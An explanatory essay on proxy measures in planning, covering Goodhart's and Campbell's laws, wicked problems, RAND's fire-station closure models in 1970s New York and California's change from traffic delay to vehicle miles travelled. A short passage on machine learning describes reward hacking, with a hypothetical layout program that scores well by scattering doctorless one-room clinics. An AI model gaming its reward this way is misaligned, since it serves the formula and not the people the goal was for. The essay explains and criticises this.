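# Machine learning when the goal is hard to specify, in urban planning and other social problems

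## Goals, objectives and proxies

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. A developer chooses a quantity to maximise or minimise, supplies data or a simulator, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the program accordingly. This works very well when the quantity captures everything that matters, as the score does in a board game, but it hardly ever does in urban planning, health care, criminal justice and public services. People want a pleasant neighbourhood, good health or a fair hearing, and nobody has turned any of these into a formula that everyone concerned would accept. So agencies optimise something else, usually a quantity they already record, and hope that improving it also achieves what they want.

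The use of proxies is much older than machine learning. Governments have collected social statistics for generations, and *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator, strictly speaking, as a set of statistics that can serve as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly. It also reports that movements to guide society by indicators tend to begin with extreme optimism, and that the people who run them become too pessimistic when social change doesn't follow. Machine learning lets planners search far more options. A planning department could once compare only a handful against its indicator, but a computer can compare millions and return the one with the highest score, even if that score is high for a bad reason.

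### A liveable district

Suppose a city council's goal is to make a new district liveable. A goal is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A computer can't optimise the word "liveable", so the council's analysts write an objective, a formula that a machine or an agency maximises or minimises. Their objective is to minimise the average walking distance from each home to the nearest school, clinic, shop and park. Walking distance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the goal in the objective.

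The average distance from homes to schools and shops is a sensible proxy, because most people like to live near them and distance is easy to compute from a map. But suppose one plan puts every home 400 metres from what it needs, while another puts nine homes in ten 250 metres away and the rest 1,500 metres away, across a railway line. The second plan has the lower average, at 375 metres, but a council that looked at the map might well prefer the first, and so discover that it cared about the worst-placed household as well as the average one. It could add that to the formula. The formula would still ignore that 400 metres up a steep hill is a long way in a wheelchair, that a nearby school is little use when it is full, and that rents in a district close to schools and shops may rise until the families it was planned for have left.

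Some of these gaps are in measurement. The council knows it wants slopes to count but lacks the data, which a better map would supply. Others are disagreements about the goal. Shopkeepers may want customers who come by car while parents want fewer cars, and a longer formula cannot settle this, because they disagree about how much weight each side should get. Even a route planner involves such a choice. The usual objective is the fastest path for a "standard" user, which may be useless to people with impaired mobility. *Are AI-driven cities optimizing for the wrong outcomes?* (Vlasova, Gonzalez Jimenez and Haidar, 2026) describes an experiment in Amsterdam in which citizen councils, with disability advocates among their members, helped design a planner that draws on the experience of people with impaired mobility.

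### How a machine pursues an objective

Supervised prediction starts from past cases, each with a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. A housing department might have 50,000 old inspections, with the age, size and owner of each building and a label for whether the inspector found a violation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the objective, prediction error, which measures how far the predictions differ from the labels. Analysts then test the model on cases they held back. The department wants to find dangerous buildings, but the label is only a proxy for danger. It records what inspectors wrote down, which depends on where they went and how strict they were. A model can therefore predict the label very accurately and still send inspectors back to the streets they already visit. Testing on the held-back cases will not reveal this problem, because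 their labels were recorded in the same way.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect more reward, a number that serves as the objective. Some researchers have built programs that lay out a district this way. Such a program might place one school or park at a time on a simulated map, receive a reward based on the resulting walking distances, and adjust itself so that placements that led to high rewards become more likely on the next attempt. After enough attempts, it may find layouts that no planner would have thought of, or ones that no planner would accept. For example, if the reward counts the clinics within 500 metres of each home but ignores their size, a scatter of one-room clinics with no doctors scores very well. Scoring well on the reward in a way that serves the goal badly is called reward hacking, and it can happen even when the program has no bugs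 and does exactly what the reward specified.

For some tasks, such as giving a helpful answer to a question, nobody can write a usable reward. Developers then often ask people to judge examples, and train a reward model on those judgements to score new outputs. The scores become the reward for a further round of training. The proxy is the approval that the reward model predicts. It can fail because people sometimes approve of bad answers, and because the reward model sometimes mispredicts what people would approve of.

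Planners can also keep two or more measures separate instead of combining them into one number. A computer then finds the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Suppose plan A has an average walk of 400 metres and gives 20% of its land to parks, plan B has 350 metres and 15%, and plan C has 420 metres and 18%. Plan C is worse than plan A on both measures, so anyone who cares only about walking and parks can discard it. Plans A and B are both on the front. Moving from A to B shortens the average walk by 50 metres but reduces parkland by five percentage points, and the council has to judge whether that is worthwhile, because more computation can't settle it. Any faults in the measures also carry over to the front. If people in the district care mostly about rents, for example, every plan on the front may be a bad one.

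### Wicked problems

Planners were arguing about whether optimisation suited their work long before they used machine learning. Under the rational planning model, which was central to modern city and transport planning, they defined the problem and the goals, listed the alternatives, evaluated them, carried out the best one and monitored the results. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that any such method fails at the first step when applied to social problems. They called these problems "wicked", meaning resistant to solution, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of chess and mathematics. A wicked problem is a social problem with no agreed formulation, no stopping point and no final test of success.

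About half of the ten properties they listed bear directly on handing such a problem to a computer. The first is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Congestion can be described as a shortage of roads, a shortage of buses, or a result of building homes far from jobs, and each description implies a different remedy and a different objective. An optimiser needs a description before it can start, so whoever writes the objective has already made much of the decision.

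Wicked problems also have no stopping rule, unlike a game of chess. Planners stop when they run out of money or the council loses patience. Training a model usually stops when the score levels off, but that doesn't show that the problem is solved. Answers to a wicked problem are better or worse rather than true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently, so a model has no set of correct answers to learn from. Waiting to see how a plan turns out doesn't provide them either, because there is no final test. A new road changes where people live and shop for decades, and a plan that looks good after two years may look bad after twenty.

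The property of social problems that fits worst with reinforcement learning is that every attempt has lasting consequences. A chess program can lose a million games while learning to play well, but a city that demolishes a street as an experiment cannot put the old neighbourhood back. Developers get round this by using simulators, where mistakes do almost no harm. But simulated residents respond only to what the developers put into the simulation, so the developers still face the difficulty of stating what people want.

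Rittel and Webber wrote that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, and that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". A good deal of useful work happens after someone has imposed those qualifications. Some later policy scholars reply that wickedness is a matter of degree, and that many parts of a wicked problem are quite tractable. For example, a city may never agree on what its bus network is for. But once it has decided that every neighbourhood should have a bus every fifteen minutes, working out how few buses can provide that is an ordinary computing problem, and anyone can check whether a proposed timetable meets the requirement. Irreversibility also varies by degree. A motorway is close to permanent, while a painted bus lane can be tried for six months and removed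 if it fails.

Vermaas, however, argued in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* that the underlying dilemmas arise from how institutions work, so better administrative methods cannot resolve them. On this view, an agency can learn from public opposition to a plan, but not if it treats that opposition as an obstacle.

The reply from degree seems right but incomplete. Timetables, routes and staffing rotas are tractable, and refusing to optimise them because cities are complicated would waste money for no gain. But the reply doesn't address who picks the tractable part, or whether the severe qualifications removed what people cared about. The fifteen-minute rule produces a solvable problem partly because it omits whether the buses go where people want to travel.

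### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Even a well-chosen proxy can stop working once an agency starts to base decisions on it. The best-known statement of this comes from monetary policy. In 1968 Charles Goodhart, a British economist, joined the Bank of England, where an open question was whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people hold. As he recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?*, he tested this on British data with the help of a colleague, Andrew Crockett, and found a fairly stable relationship. The Bank used the finding as one argument for dropping the direct limits on bank credit that had applied more or less continuously since 1939. If interest rates had a dependable effect on the demand for money, the Bank could rely on interest rates alone. The new system began in 1971.

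Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the reform itself. Banks now competed so hard for deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not preferred, went on behaving as before. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper that contains the law, Goodhart (1984) called the British experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". He saw a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship that broke down most emphatically was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had picked as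 its main indicator.

Goodhart made the observation in what he describes as a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, that any regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities, according to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers. Goodhart's wording is more careful, since "tend to" allows for measures that keep working. Here, Goodhart's law means the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once it becomes a target.

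Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had a similar idea at about the same time. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell went further than Goodhart by claiming that relying on an indicator can also damage the work it measures.

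In one of Campbell's examples, some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could leave a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, probably including some he had not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors whose fees depended on pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to particular questions on it. Campbell thought test scores might be good indicators under ordinary teaching but lost their value when they became its aim. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also noted that people in Chicago distrusted the voting figures, despite elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. He attributed this to the fact that jobs, money and power had always depended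 on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census to decide anything.

### Four ways a proxy fails

The money-supply case and the Texarkana case are plainly different sorts of failure, and Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four.

Regressional failure arises because every proxy contains some error, so picking the highest scores also means picking cases in which the error raised the score. Extremal failure arises when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone had observed its link with the goal, and the link does not hold there. Causal failure arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated for some indirect reason, and an intervention that raises the proxy breaks the correlation. Adversarial failure arises when people with their own goals learn what the proxy is and adapt their behaviour to it.

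A city could run into all four problems with a single measure. Suppose it notices that pleasant districts tend to have many cafés, and starts to rank districts by their number of cafés. The top of the ranking will include an ordinary district that has many cafés because it surrounds a railway station (regressional). If planners push the number far beyond anything in the existing city, they may create a nightlife strip that is too noisy to sleep in (extremal). If the city subsidises cafés in a district that people avoid because of its foul air, the air stays foul (causal). And once grants depend on the count, landlords may put coffee machines in kiosks so that they qualify as cafés (adversarial).

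Sorting the failures is useful because the remedies differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, treats regressional failure as apparently the easiest to overcome, since someone who knows roughly how noisy a proxy is can discount high scores accordingly. This corrects the estimate, but Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the proxy and the goal still diverge as long as the measure is inexact. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the change can be sudden and can't be predicted from the earlier data. Stopping short of the highest possible score helps, and researchers have tried to work out in simulations how far short to stop. Causal failure calls for an experiment in which researchers change the proxy and check whether the goal changes too. Adversarial failure has no tidy remedy. An agency can keep its measure secret,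 but a public body usually has to tell people how it makes decisions about them.

The four kinds of failure often occur together, and real cases do not always fit just one. The collapse of Goodhart's money relationship looks causal, because the Bank's reform changed how banks behaved, but it was also partly adversarial, since banks and borrowers were pursuing profits under the new rules. All four get worse as optimisation increases, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant single out artificial intelligence. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses their classification and adds that the online environment and current business practices make the failures worse.

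### Tasks with a checker and tasks without one

In 1973 mathematics was a standard example of a tame problem, and by late 2026 machines were solving some of the hardest problems in it. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of computation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture has a consequence for a whole range of optimisation problems. On the usual assumptions, no fast algorithm can approximate their solutions even slightly better than a standard method already does. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a far-reaching claim about functions that are closely related to the prime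 numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. No mathematician could read that much, but a computer can check it, so nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true.

With a checker of this kind, a machine can make an enormous number of attempts and keep the one that passes, and the result will be correct however strange the method that found it. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, but it is short compared with the proof. Optimising harder does no harm, because passing the check is very nearly the same as proving the theorem.

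They are not quite the same as doing mathematics, though. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper "so horribly written" that she could not read it without help from an AI. Aaronson wrote that, a day after the release, humans seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs. Mathematicians want to know both that a theorem is true and why, and the checker confirms only that it is true. Even in this setting, which is about the most favourable there is, there was more progress on the part of the goal that the machine could test than on the part it could not.

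No program can check a city plan and certify that people will be glad to live there in thirty years. A computer can only verify the plan's score on the formula, and a search that makes millions of attempts will find a plan with a very high score. The kind of search that finds an unexpected proof can also find the one-room clinics if the objective is loose.

Even so, cities are adopting these tools at a scale that UN Geneva (2026), reporting from the World Urban Forum in Baku, calls unprecedented. Barcelona and Madrid run digital twins, which are simulations of urban systems such as traffic and pollution that let planners test changes before making them. Dubai uses AI to manage traffic. Vlasova and colleagues report that sensor-based traffic systems in Barcelona have cut travel times by up to 30%, though this figure is a maximum and doesn't show the saving on a typical trip. They are much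 less sure that such systems make a city fairer. A model that allocates services by measured demand, or that performs best where there are plenty of sensors, may direct resources away from the neighbourhoods that already have the least. They also cite a large review of urban AI research, which found that just over 1% of studies engaged directly with established urban theory and that technological possibilities, rather than real-world problems, drove nearly half of the research.

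They explain how the harm can occur but do not measure how often it does. Finding that out requires cases in which an agency acted on its proxy and someone later checked what happened to the people affected.

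## Closing fire stations in New York by a response-time model

New York's fire department could barely keep up in the late 1960s. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, report that alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968 while firefighting resources hardly grew. One company in the Bronx (a fire engine or ladder truck with its crew) went out about 9,000 times in 1969, roughly once an hour. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay's administration and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had grown out of military planning, founded the New York City-RAND Institute. The fire department was one of its first clients.

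Kolesar worked on the fire project and gives an insider's account of it. The analysts slept in firehouses, sat beside dispatchers and spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records. Some of their early work clearly improved the service. Swersey (1971), in *Applications of Systems Analysis to Urban Fire Protection*, found that dispatching delays grew steeply once a borough had more than about 25 alarms an hour, because one person was making every decision. The department divided Brooklyn between two decision-makers, who in one test hour sent companies to 43 alarms, more than the office had ever handled in an hour. The dispute is about later work, done when the city wanted fewer fire companies and needed a way to choose which ones to cut.

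### Why the analysts measured travel time

Swersey stated the department's goal as minimising the loss of life and property. The analysts could not say how many more lives a fire company would save in one place than in another. The team's *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975) presumes that faster responses mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted by Thomson, 2012, in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*).

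At least one of them, Edward Ignall, was uneasy about this. In 1972 or 1973 he wrote a memo asking his colleagues what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed comparing the damage in past fires with the distance the first company had travelled, and listed the obstacles. The records gave map distances instead of response times, and had no good measure of how big a fire was when the crew arrived. Some fires burned for a long time before anyone noticed them, and some grew much faster than others. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from a 1998 book, describes the memo. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who wrote the book, are urban epidemiologists and have been the project's most persistent critics.

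RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* tried to measure how the severity of fires varied with the distance fire companies travelled. It estimated that between 3% and 7% of fires had already destroyed more than 15% of a building's contents when the dispatcher sent a company. In buildings that were not fireproof, the share of fires that were serious when the company arrived typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile. The starting figures are small, so this probably means 5% of the existing share, in which case an extra mile would turn 100 serious fires into 105. That effect is weak, though errors in the distances would make it look weaker than it was.

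An experiment could have given a better answer, but the department would have had to remove companies from a district and watch what happened. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker called this "an unthinkable procedure" in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (1978).

Travel time, by contrast, was easy to measure. In 1971, fifteen fire companies timed more than 2,000 trips with stopwatches, over the objections of the firefighters' union. Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, a guide to RAND's models for other cities, reports that trips longer than about 0.4 miles took, on average, 0.65 minutes plus 1.7 minutes per mile. Wallace and Wallace object that eleven of the fifteen units were in Lower Manhattan and that none was an engine company. This objection seems fairly weak, since Walker reports very similar results from other cities. Their more serious objection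 is that the timing stopped at the alarm box, when getting water onto a fire in a crowded tenement could take up to ten more minutes.

### The square-root law

Kolesar asked why no simple law linked the number of fire companies to the protection they gave. Edward Blum, who led the project, replied that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, because "distance is the square root of area". They spent months deriving and testing this relationship, and *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances* (Kolesar and Blum, 1973) presents the result.

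Suppose a region has an area A and N available companies, spread evenly. Each company covers an area of A/N. If that area is a square, its side is √(A/N), and every distance inside it grows or shrinks in proportion to the side. Put the firehouse in the middle of the square, with streets parallel to the sides. An engine then travels a quarter of the side east or west, on average, and another quarter north or south, which makes half the side in all. So the average distance D is

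D = c × √(A/N)

where c is 0.5 in this example. A different street plan or a less regular scatter of firehouses changes c but leaves the square root alone. Walker reports that c came out at about 0.55 for fire companies in the cities where RAND worked.

In a region of 20 square miles with 20 companies, the average distance is half a mile. Under the formula, closing one company multiplies that distance by √(20/19), or 1.026. The increase of 2.6% is about 70 feet, which an engine covers in little more than a second. A closure therefore appears to delay engines very little, and it would save the salaries of a whole company.

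Companies that are out at a fire can't answer another alarm, so the working version of the formula replaces N with M − b, where M is the number of companies in the region and b is the average number busy. Analysts find b by multiplying the alarms per hour by the company-hours each alarm takes. With five alarms an hour and two company-hours for each, ten companies are busy on average.

Kolesar and his colleagues tested the law mainly on a computer simulation of the Bronx, with alarms at 358 locations. In one typical run, distance varied as the number of available companies raised to the power −0.501, compared with −0.5 for an exact square-root law. The fit is close, but it compares one model with another. Ignall and colleagues wrote that they were skipping the question of whether the simulation matched reality, which they took as already established. The Wallaces made this one of their main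 objections.

### What the average leaves out

The 2.6% is correct only if the other 19 companies move so that they are evenly spaced again. If they stay where they are, and the closed firehouse had neighbours on all four sides, the average distance for residents of the square mile that lost its company rises from half a mile to five-sixths of a mile. The engine takes more than half a minute longer to reach them, and nothing changes for anyone else. The average distance across the whole region still rises by only 3.3%, so a regional average is a poor guide to which residents a closure harms.

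Closing a company adds more distance when many of the others are busy. If 15 of the 20 are out on a summer evening, the nearest of the remaining five is a mile away on average, and closing one company raises that to 1.12 miles, an increase of nearly 12%. A planner who averages quiet and busy hours before using the formula will miss much of this effect. If 18 companies are free half of the time and two are free the other half, the average is ten, for which the formula gives 0.71 miles, but the average distance over the two periods is actually 1.05 miles. The average distance per alarm is even longer, because most alarms come in the busy period.

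Ignall and colleagues knew about this effect, which mathematicians call Jensen's inequality, and judged the error acceptably small. But they kept the alarm rate constant within each simulation run, so no run mixed quiet and busy periods. Walker's guide tells planners that they can do the calculation separately for each period. According to Wallace and Wallace, RAND did separate peak from off-peak hours, but assumed that the off-peak alarm rate was 40% of the peak rate.

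The distance to the nearest company is also a poor guide to how far away the second one is, and a serious fire needs several companies. In the simulated South Bronx, when ladder companies were free about 95% of the time, roughly four alarms in five got the two ladders the rules required. When the companies were free 62% of the time, only one alarm in three got both.

Walker was open about most of these limits. He called the square-root model a tool for rough estimates and warned that it doesn't account for particular firehouses, particular fires or major barriers to travel. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* says RAND overlooked one such barrier, the river between Harlem and the South Bronx. RAND later built a siting model that used the actual position of each firehouse and alarm box. But that model assumes every company is in its firehouse when an alarm comes in, which Walker thought acceptable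 where companies were free at least 90% of the time. For big cities with busier companies, he recommended the full simulation. Even so, Green and Kolesar write that the siting model was central to New York's later closures.

### Which companies closed

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others, saving over $5 million a year. The square-root model was the department's main tool for this decision. More rounds of cuts followed from 1974, when the city was running out of money and the mayor's office asked directly for closures. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations and ten disbanded companies by 1978. Thomson cites the Wallaces' count of 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. The two sides evidently counted different things, but they agree that the department gave up a noticeable part of its fire coverage.

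The analysts had two reasonable objectives to choose from. They could minimise the average travel time to all fires in the city, which favours places with many fires, or give every region the same travel time. RAND's allocation model, which the city used in 1974 and 1975, had a setting that moved between the two, so a fire chief could compare their effects.

New York leaned towards equal response times. According to Wallace and Wallace, the analysts sorted neighbourhoods into seven classes of hazard, and areas with faster responses than others in their class lost companies until they came close to the average. This would have been fair if fires had been evenly spread, but the department had put extra companies where buildings burned most often, so engines there had shorter distances to travel. In 1968 the unions had won sixteen new companies for poor neighbourhoods, usually as second sections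 of companies that could not cope.

Under this measure, a sign of danger therefore counted as evidence that an area had more fire companies than it needed. Thomson concludes that 27 of the 35 cuts were in the areas with the greatest need for protection. The first round removed companies from Brownsville, in Brooklyn, and the South Bronx, which were both poor, crowded and mostly black or Puerto Rican. Thomson found the same pattern decades later. At least 20 of the 26 closures that the city made in 2003 or proposed in 2011 were in high-need areas, and average response time was again one of the criteria.

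### Did the closures burn the Bronx?

Fire and abandonment emptied large parts of the South Bronx, Brownsville and Bushwick during the 1970s. The Wallaces largely blame the closures. They argue that fires and abandoned buildings both spread from block to block like a contagious disease, and that fire companies had been containing both. *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (Wallace and Wallace, 1983) traced one such outbreak in Bushwick between 1976 and 1978. The journalist Joe Flood brought the charge to a wider public in 2010 with *The Fires*. Its publisher's summary attributes the displacement of more than 600,000 people entirely to the withdrawal of fire protection on the basis of RAND's models.

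The modellers disagree. Green and Kolesar write that the mayor's office demanded the cuts and that the models helped to find the ones likely to do least harm. Other considerations, "some overtly political", also affected the choice. The union and several neighbourhoods sued, and the city won, partly because of the analysis behind its decisions. The team had also noticed that New York kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock although fires peaked in the evening. It proposed several ways to match the number on duty to demand, and the union defeated them all. After the Wallaces put their case in the journal *Management Science*, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* complained that they had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, still presented the project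 as a success that others could learn from.

The prizes, savings and court rulings that the modellers cite don't show whether more people lost their homes. But the dates count against the critics' strongest claims. Alarms had nearly doubled before RAND gave any advice. The Wallaces themselves date the start of the fire contagion to 1968, four years before the first closure, and report that landlords were already abandoning buildings in the most crowded neighbourhoods by 1969. That year, the city's planners expected residents to vacate at least two-thirds of the homes in the South Bronx within five years. Studies that the Wallaces cite found that abandonment spread similarly in Philadelphia and Indianapolis, so New York's fire cuts can hardly be the main reason for it.

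Budget cuts alone don't explain the closures. The city would surely have closed some companies in the crisis of the mid-1970s even without a formula, but the first closures came before the crisis, and a shortage of money doesn't explain where the city made the cuts. Politics partly explains the locations. Wallace and Wallace report that the only companies to reopen were ones the city had closed after 1974, mostly in racially integrated areas with the influence to fight back. They also connect the closures to "planned shrinkage", the idea that a city should withdraw services from declining districts, which the housing administrator Roger Starr urged openly in 1976. But that was after most of the closures, and his views don't show what the fire analysts intended.

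Separating these causes would require comparing neighbourhoods that lost companies with similar ones that kept them. This is hard because the city took companies from the places with the most fires, which would probably have kept having the most fires anyway. RAND's estimate of 5% per mile suggests that longer trips alone did modest damage. However, the estimate doesn't account for the lack of a second ladder, the smaller crews that the department introduced in 1975, or neighbouring buildings that catch fire or empty out afterwards.

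On this evidence, the closures probably made the disaster worse but did not start it, and nobody has measured the size of their effect well. There is much stronger evidence that the models directed cuts towards the neighbourhoods that burned most, and that the department went ahead without checking how deaths and damage changed when a company left. Better data might have been available. In 2008 Thomson worked for the department on ways to measure property loss and obtained five years of data on insurance payouts for fires, but the department never published them.

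### Lee's requiem for large models

Planners were losing faith in computer models of cities at the time. *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), by the American planner Douglass Lee, was the best-known attack. It criticized programs that tried to simulate the land use and transport of a whole metropolitan area. Lee listed seven "sins" of these models, including that they tried to do too much at once, needed far more data than cities had, were very expensive, and were so complicated that nobody could tell why they produced a given result. The most famous city model of the period, Jay Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969), simulated the growth and decay of an imaginary city. Forrester concluded from it that building homes for the poor would make the city's decline worse.

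Lee advised planners to start from a particular policy problem and to build simple models that people could understand. The fire models meet this standard well. They dealt with one service, a planner could work the main formula on a desk calculator, and a run of the allocation model cost about twenty cents. They still helped the city take fire companies from the wrong places, because travel time was a poor measure of who needed protection. Their simplicity made this mistake easier to find, since the Wallaces could follow every step and say which one they rejected.

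In a 1994 retrospective, Lee held that most of his objections still applied, although computing had become cheap. Michael Wegener replied in the same journal issue with a survey of about a dozen urban models in use. ISO, a company that rates local fire protection for American insurers, still uses the RAND equation to estimate travel times. MTAS's guide for Tennessee towns, *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, suggests using the equation to find how large an area a station can serve if its first unit is to arrive within four minutes on 90% of calls. Unlike a target for average travel time, such a target limits how many households a town can leave with a long wait.

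## Traffic delay as the measure of a good street

Traffic engineers also work with travel time, but they usually count the time drivers lose in queues. American engineers turn this delay into a grade called level of service. San Diego County's *What is Senate Bill 743?* describes the scale, which runs from A, for free-flowing traffic, to F, for "forced flow". At a junction with traffic lights, the grade depends on the average delay per vehicle. A delay of up to 10 seconds earns an A, 35 to 55 seconds a D, 55 to 80 seconds an E, and more than 80 seconds an F. A bus with 60 passengers counts as one vehicle, and the average leaves out people waiting to cross on foot.

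Measuring traffic delay is a reasonable way to find a badly timed signal, but California also used it to measure environmental harm. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to determine whether a project they are about to approve may significantly damage the environment, and to reduce the damage where feasible. According to the Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's analysis *AB 2552 (Ávila Farías)* (2026), agencies historically judged a project's effect on transport by whether it would delay cars at junctions or congest nearby roads. Delay had some basis as a proxy for environmental harm, since cars in a queue burn fuel and pollute the air.

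### How the grades favoured the urban edge

Suppose a developer wants to build 200 homes, and the city treats a D as acceptable and an E as significant harm. On a site near the centre, the closest busy junction already delays each car by 53 seconds. The new residents' cars raise this to 56 seconds, the grade drops from D to E, and the project fails. On a field at the edge of the city, the nearest junction delays each car by 12 seconds. The same homes raise this to 18 seconds, twice the increase at the central site, but the grade is still a B and the project passes.

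Now suppose each resident drives 12 miles a day from the central site and 30 from the field at the edge. The homes on the field produce two and a half times as much driving, but most of it is far from the site. It is spread over dozens of junctions and adds too few cars at any one of them to change its grade. So the test penalised whichever project was the last to add traffic to a crowded junction, and crowded junctions are mostly in places where many people already live and work.

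A developer who failed the test had to reduce the delay, and the obvious way was to give cars more room. CEQA Developments' *AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the remedy was often extra lanes and larger junctions, which frequently led people to drive more. Wider roads also take longer to cross on foot. In a built-up area there may be no land for another lane, so the developer must propose fewer homes or look for a site further out. A bus lane that took a lane away from cars could fail the same test.

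The legal article *California Modernizes Transportation Impacts Analysis Under CEQA* adds that in the long term the extra drivers bring back the congestion and cause more pollution, and that a typical project review ignored this. This is a clear case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure. Congestion and dirty air tend to occur together, but widening a road to relieve congestion can make the air dirtier. Cruickshank (2013), in *Traffic Impact May Get Some Reform Under Smaller CEQA Bill*, repeated a description of the rule as "the single greatest promoter of sprawl" in California. That seems hard to prove, because many other laws and subsidies also favoured suburbs, but the rule certainly encouraged sprawl.

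### Counting miles instead of delay

The reform was part of Senate Bill 743, which Darrell Steinberg, the leader of the state Senate, put forward in 2013 in place of a broader overhaul of CEQA. Cruickshank describes the bill as designed to speed up a new basketball arena for the Sacramento Kings. It also required the state's planning office to write new transport criteria that would promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, networks that serve more than cars, and a mix of land uses.

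The office chose vehicle miles travelled, or VMT, the amount and distance of car travel that a project causes. Cities with nearly a fifth of California's population switched early, and the rule applied statewide from July 2020. The California Code of Regulations' *Determining the Significance of Transportation Impacts* now states that "a project's effect on automobile delay shall not constitute a significant environmental impact", except for projects that add road capacity, where agencies may still choose their measure.

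The *Technical Advisory on Evaluating Transportation Impacts in CEQA* (Governor's Office of Planning and Research, 2018) set out the reasoning. Transport produced half of California's greenhouse gas emissions, and the state's air regulator had concluded that cleaner cars and fuels would not be enough to meet the climate targets. Driving also causes crashes and breaks up wildlife habitat, so a mile in an electric car still does some harm, although vehicle miles travelled (VMT) counts it the same as a mile in a petrol car. The advisory also cited studies of Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area that suggested making developers fix delay could leave people with fewer destinations within reach.

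It recommended these thresholds, which agencies may adopt or replace with their own:

| Project | Sign of significant harm |
|---|---|
| Homes | Driving per resident is less than 15% below the existing regional or city average |
| Offices | Driving per employee is less than 15% below the existing regional average |
| Shops | Total driving in the area goes up |

The 15% figure comes from the climate targets. In the air regulator's scenario for meeting them, each Californian would drive about 14.3% less than at present counting all vehicles, or 16.8% less counting only cars and light trucks. If the regional average is 22 miles per person per day, the threshold is 18.7 miles, so the 200 homes would pass on the central site, at 12 miles, and fail in the field, at 30, which is the reverse of the result under the old measure.

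Shops have a different test because a new shop mostly redirects trips people already make. A local grocery can shorten those trips, while a very large store on the ring road may lengthen them.

The office also suggested ways to skip the calculation. An agency can generally presume that a project does little harm if it generates fewer than 110 trips a day, stands within half a mile of a major transit stop, or consists entirely of affordable homes in a built-up area. The presumption near transit may not hold if the developer adds more parking than the city requires, or replaces affordable homes with a smaller number of expensive ones. In the second case, the households that have to leave may drive so much farther that total driving rises, even though the new residents drive very little.

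The reform clearly changed which projects pass, but it is much less clear that Californians drive less because of it. The statewide rule took effect a few months into a pandemic that had emptied the roads, so simply comparing driving before and after would be almost useless. There is better evidence for the assumption behind the rule. The Assembly committee cites a 2014 analysis of more than 36,000 households, in which lower-income households within half a mile of transit drove 25% to 30% fewer miles than similar households elsewhere. Those within a quarter of a mile of frequent transit drove nearly 50% less. Some of these people probably chose to live near a station because they didn't want to drive, so the figures likely overstate how much a new building there would reduce driving. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Building More Homes Reduces Overall Driving*, reports on more recent research that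 also emphasizes where homes are built.

### Estimates, rural homes and payments

An engineer can measure delay at a junction with a stopwatch, but agencies need models to estimate how far the residents of an unbuilt house will drive. Some models follow a person's whole chain of journeys, while others count only separate trips that begin or end at home. The planning office warned agencies to use the same method for the project and for the threshold, because otherwise the choice of method alone could decide whether a project passed.

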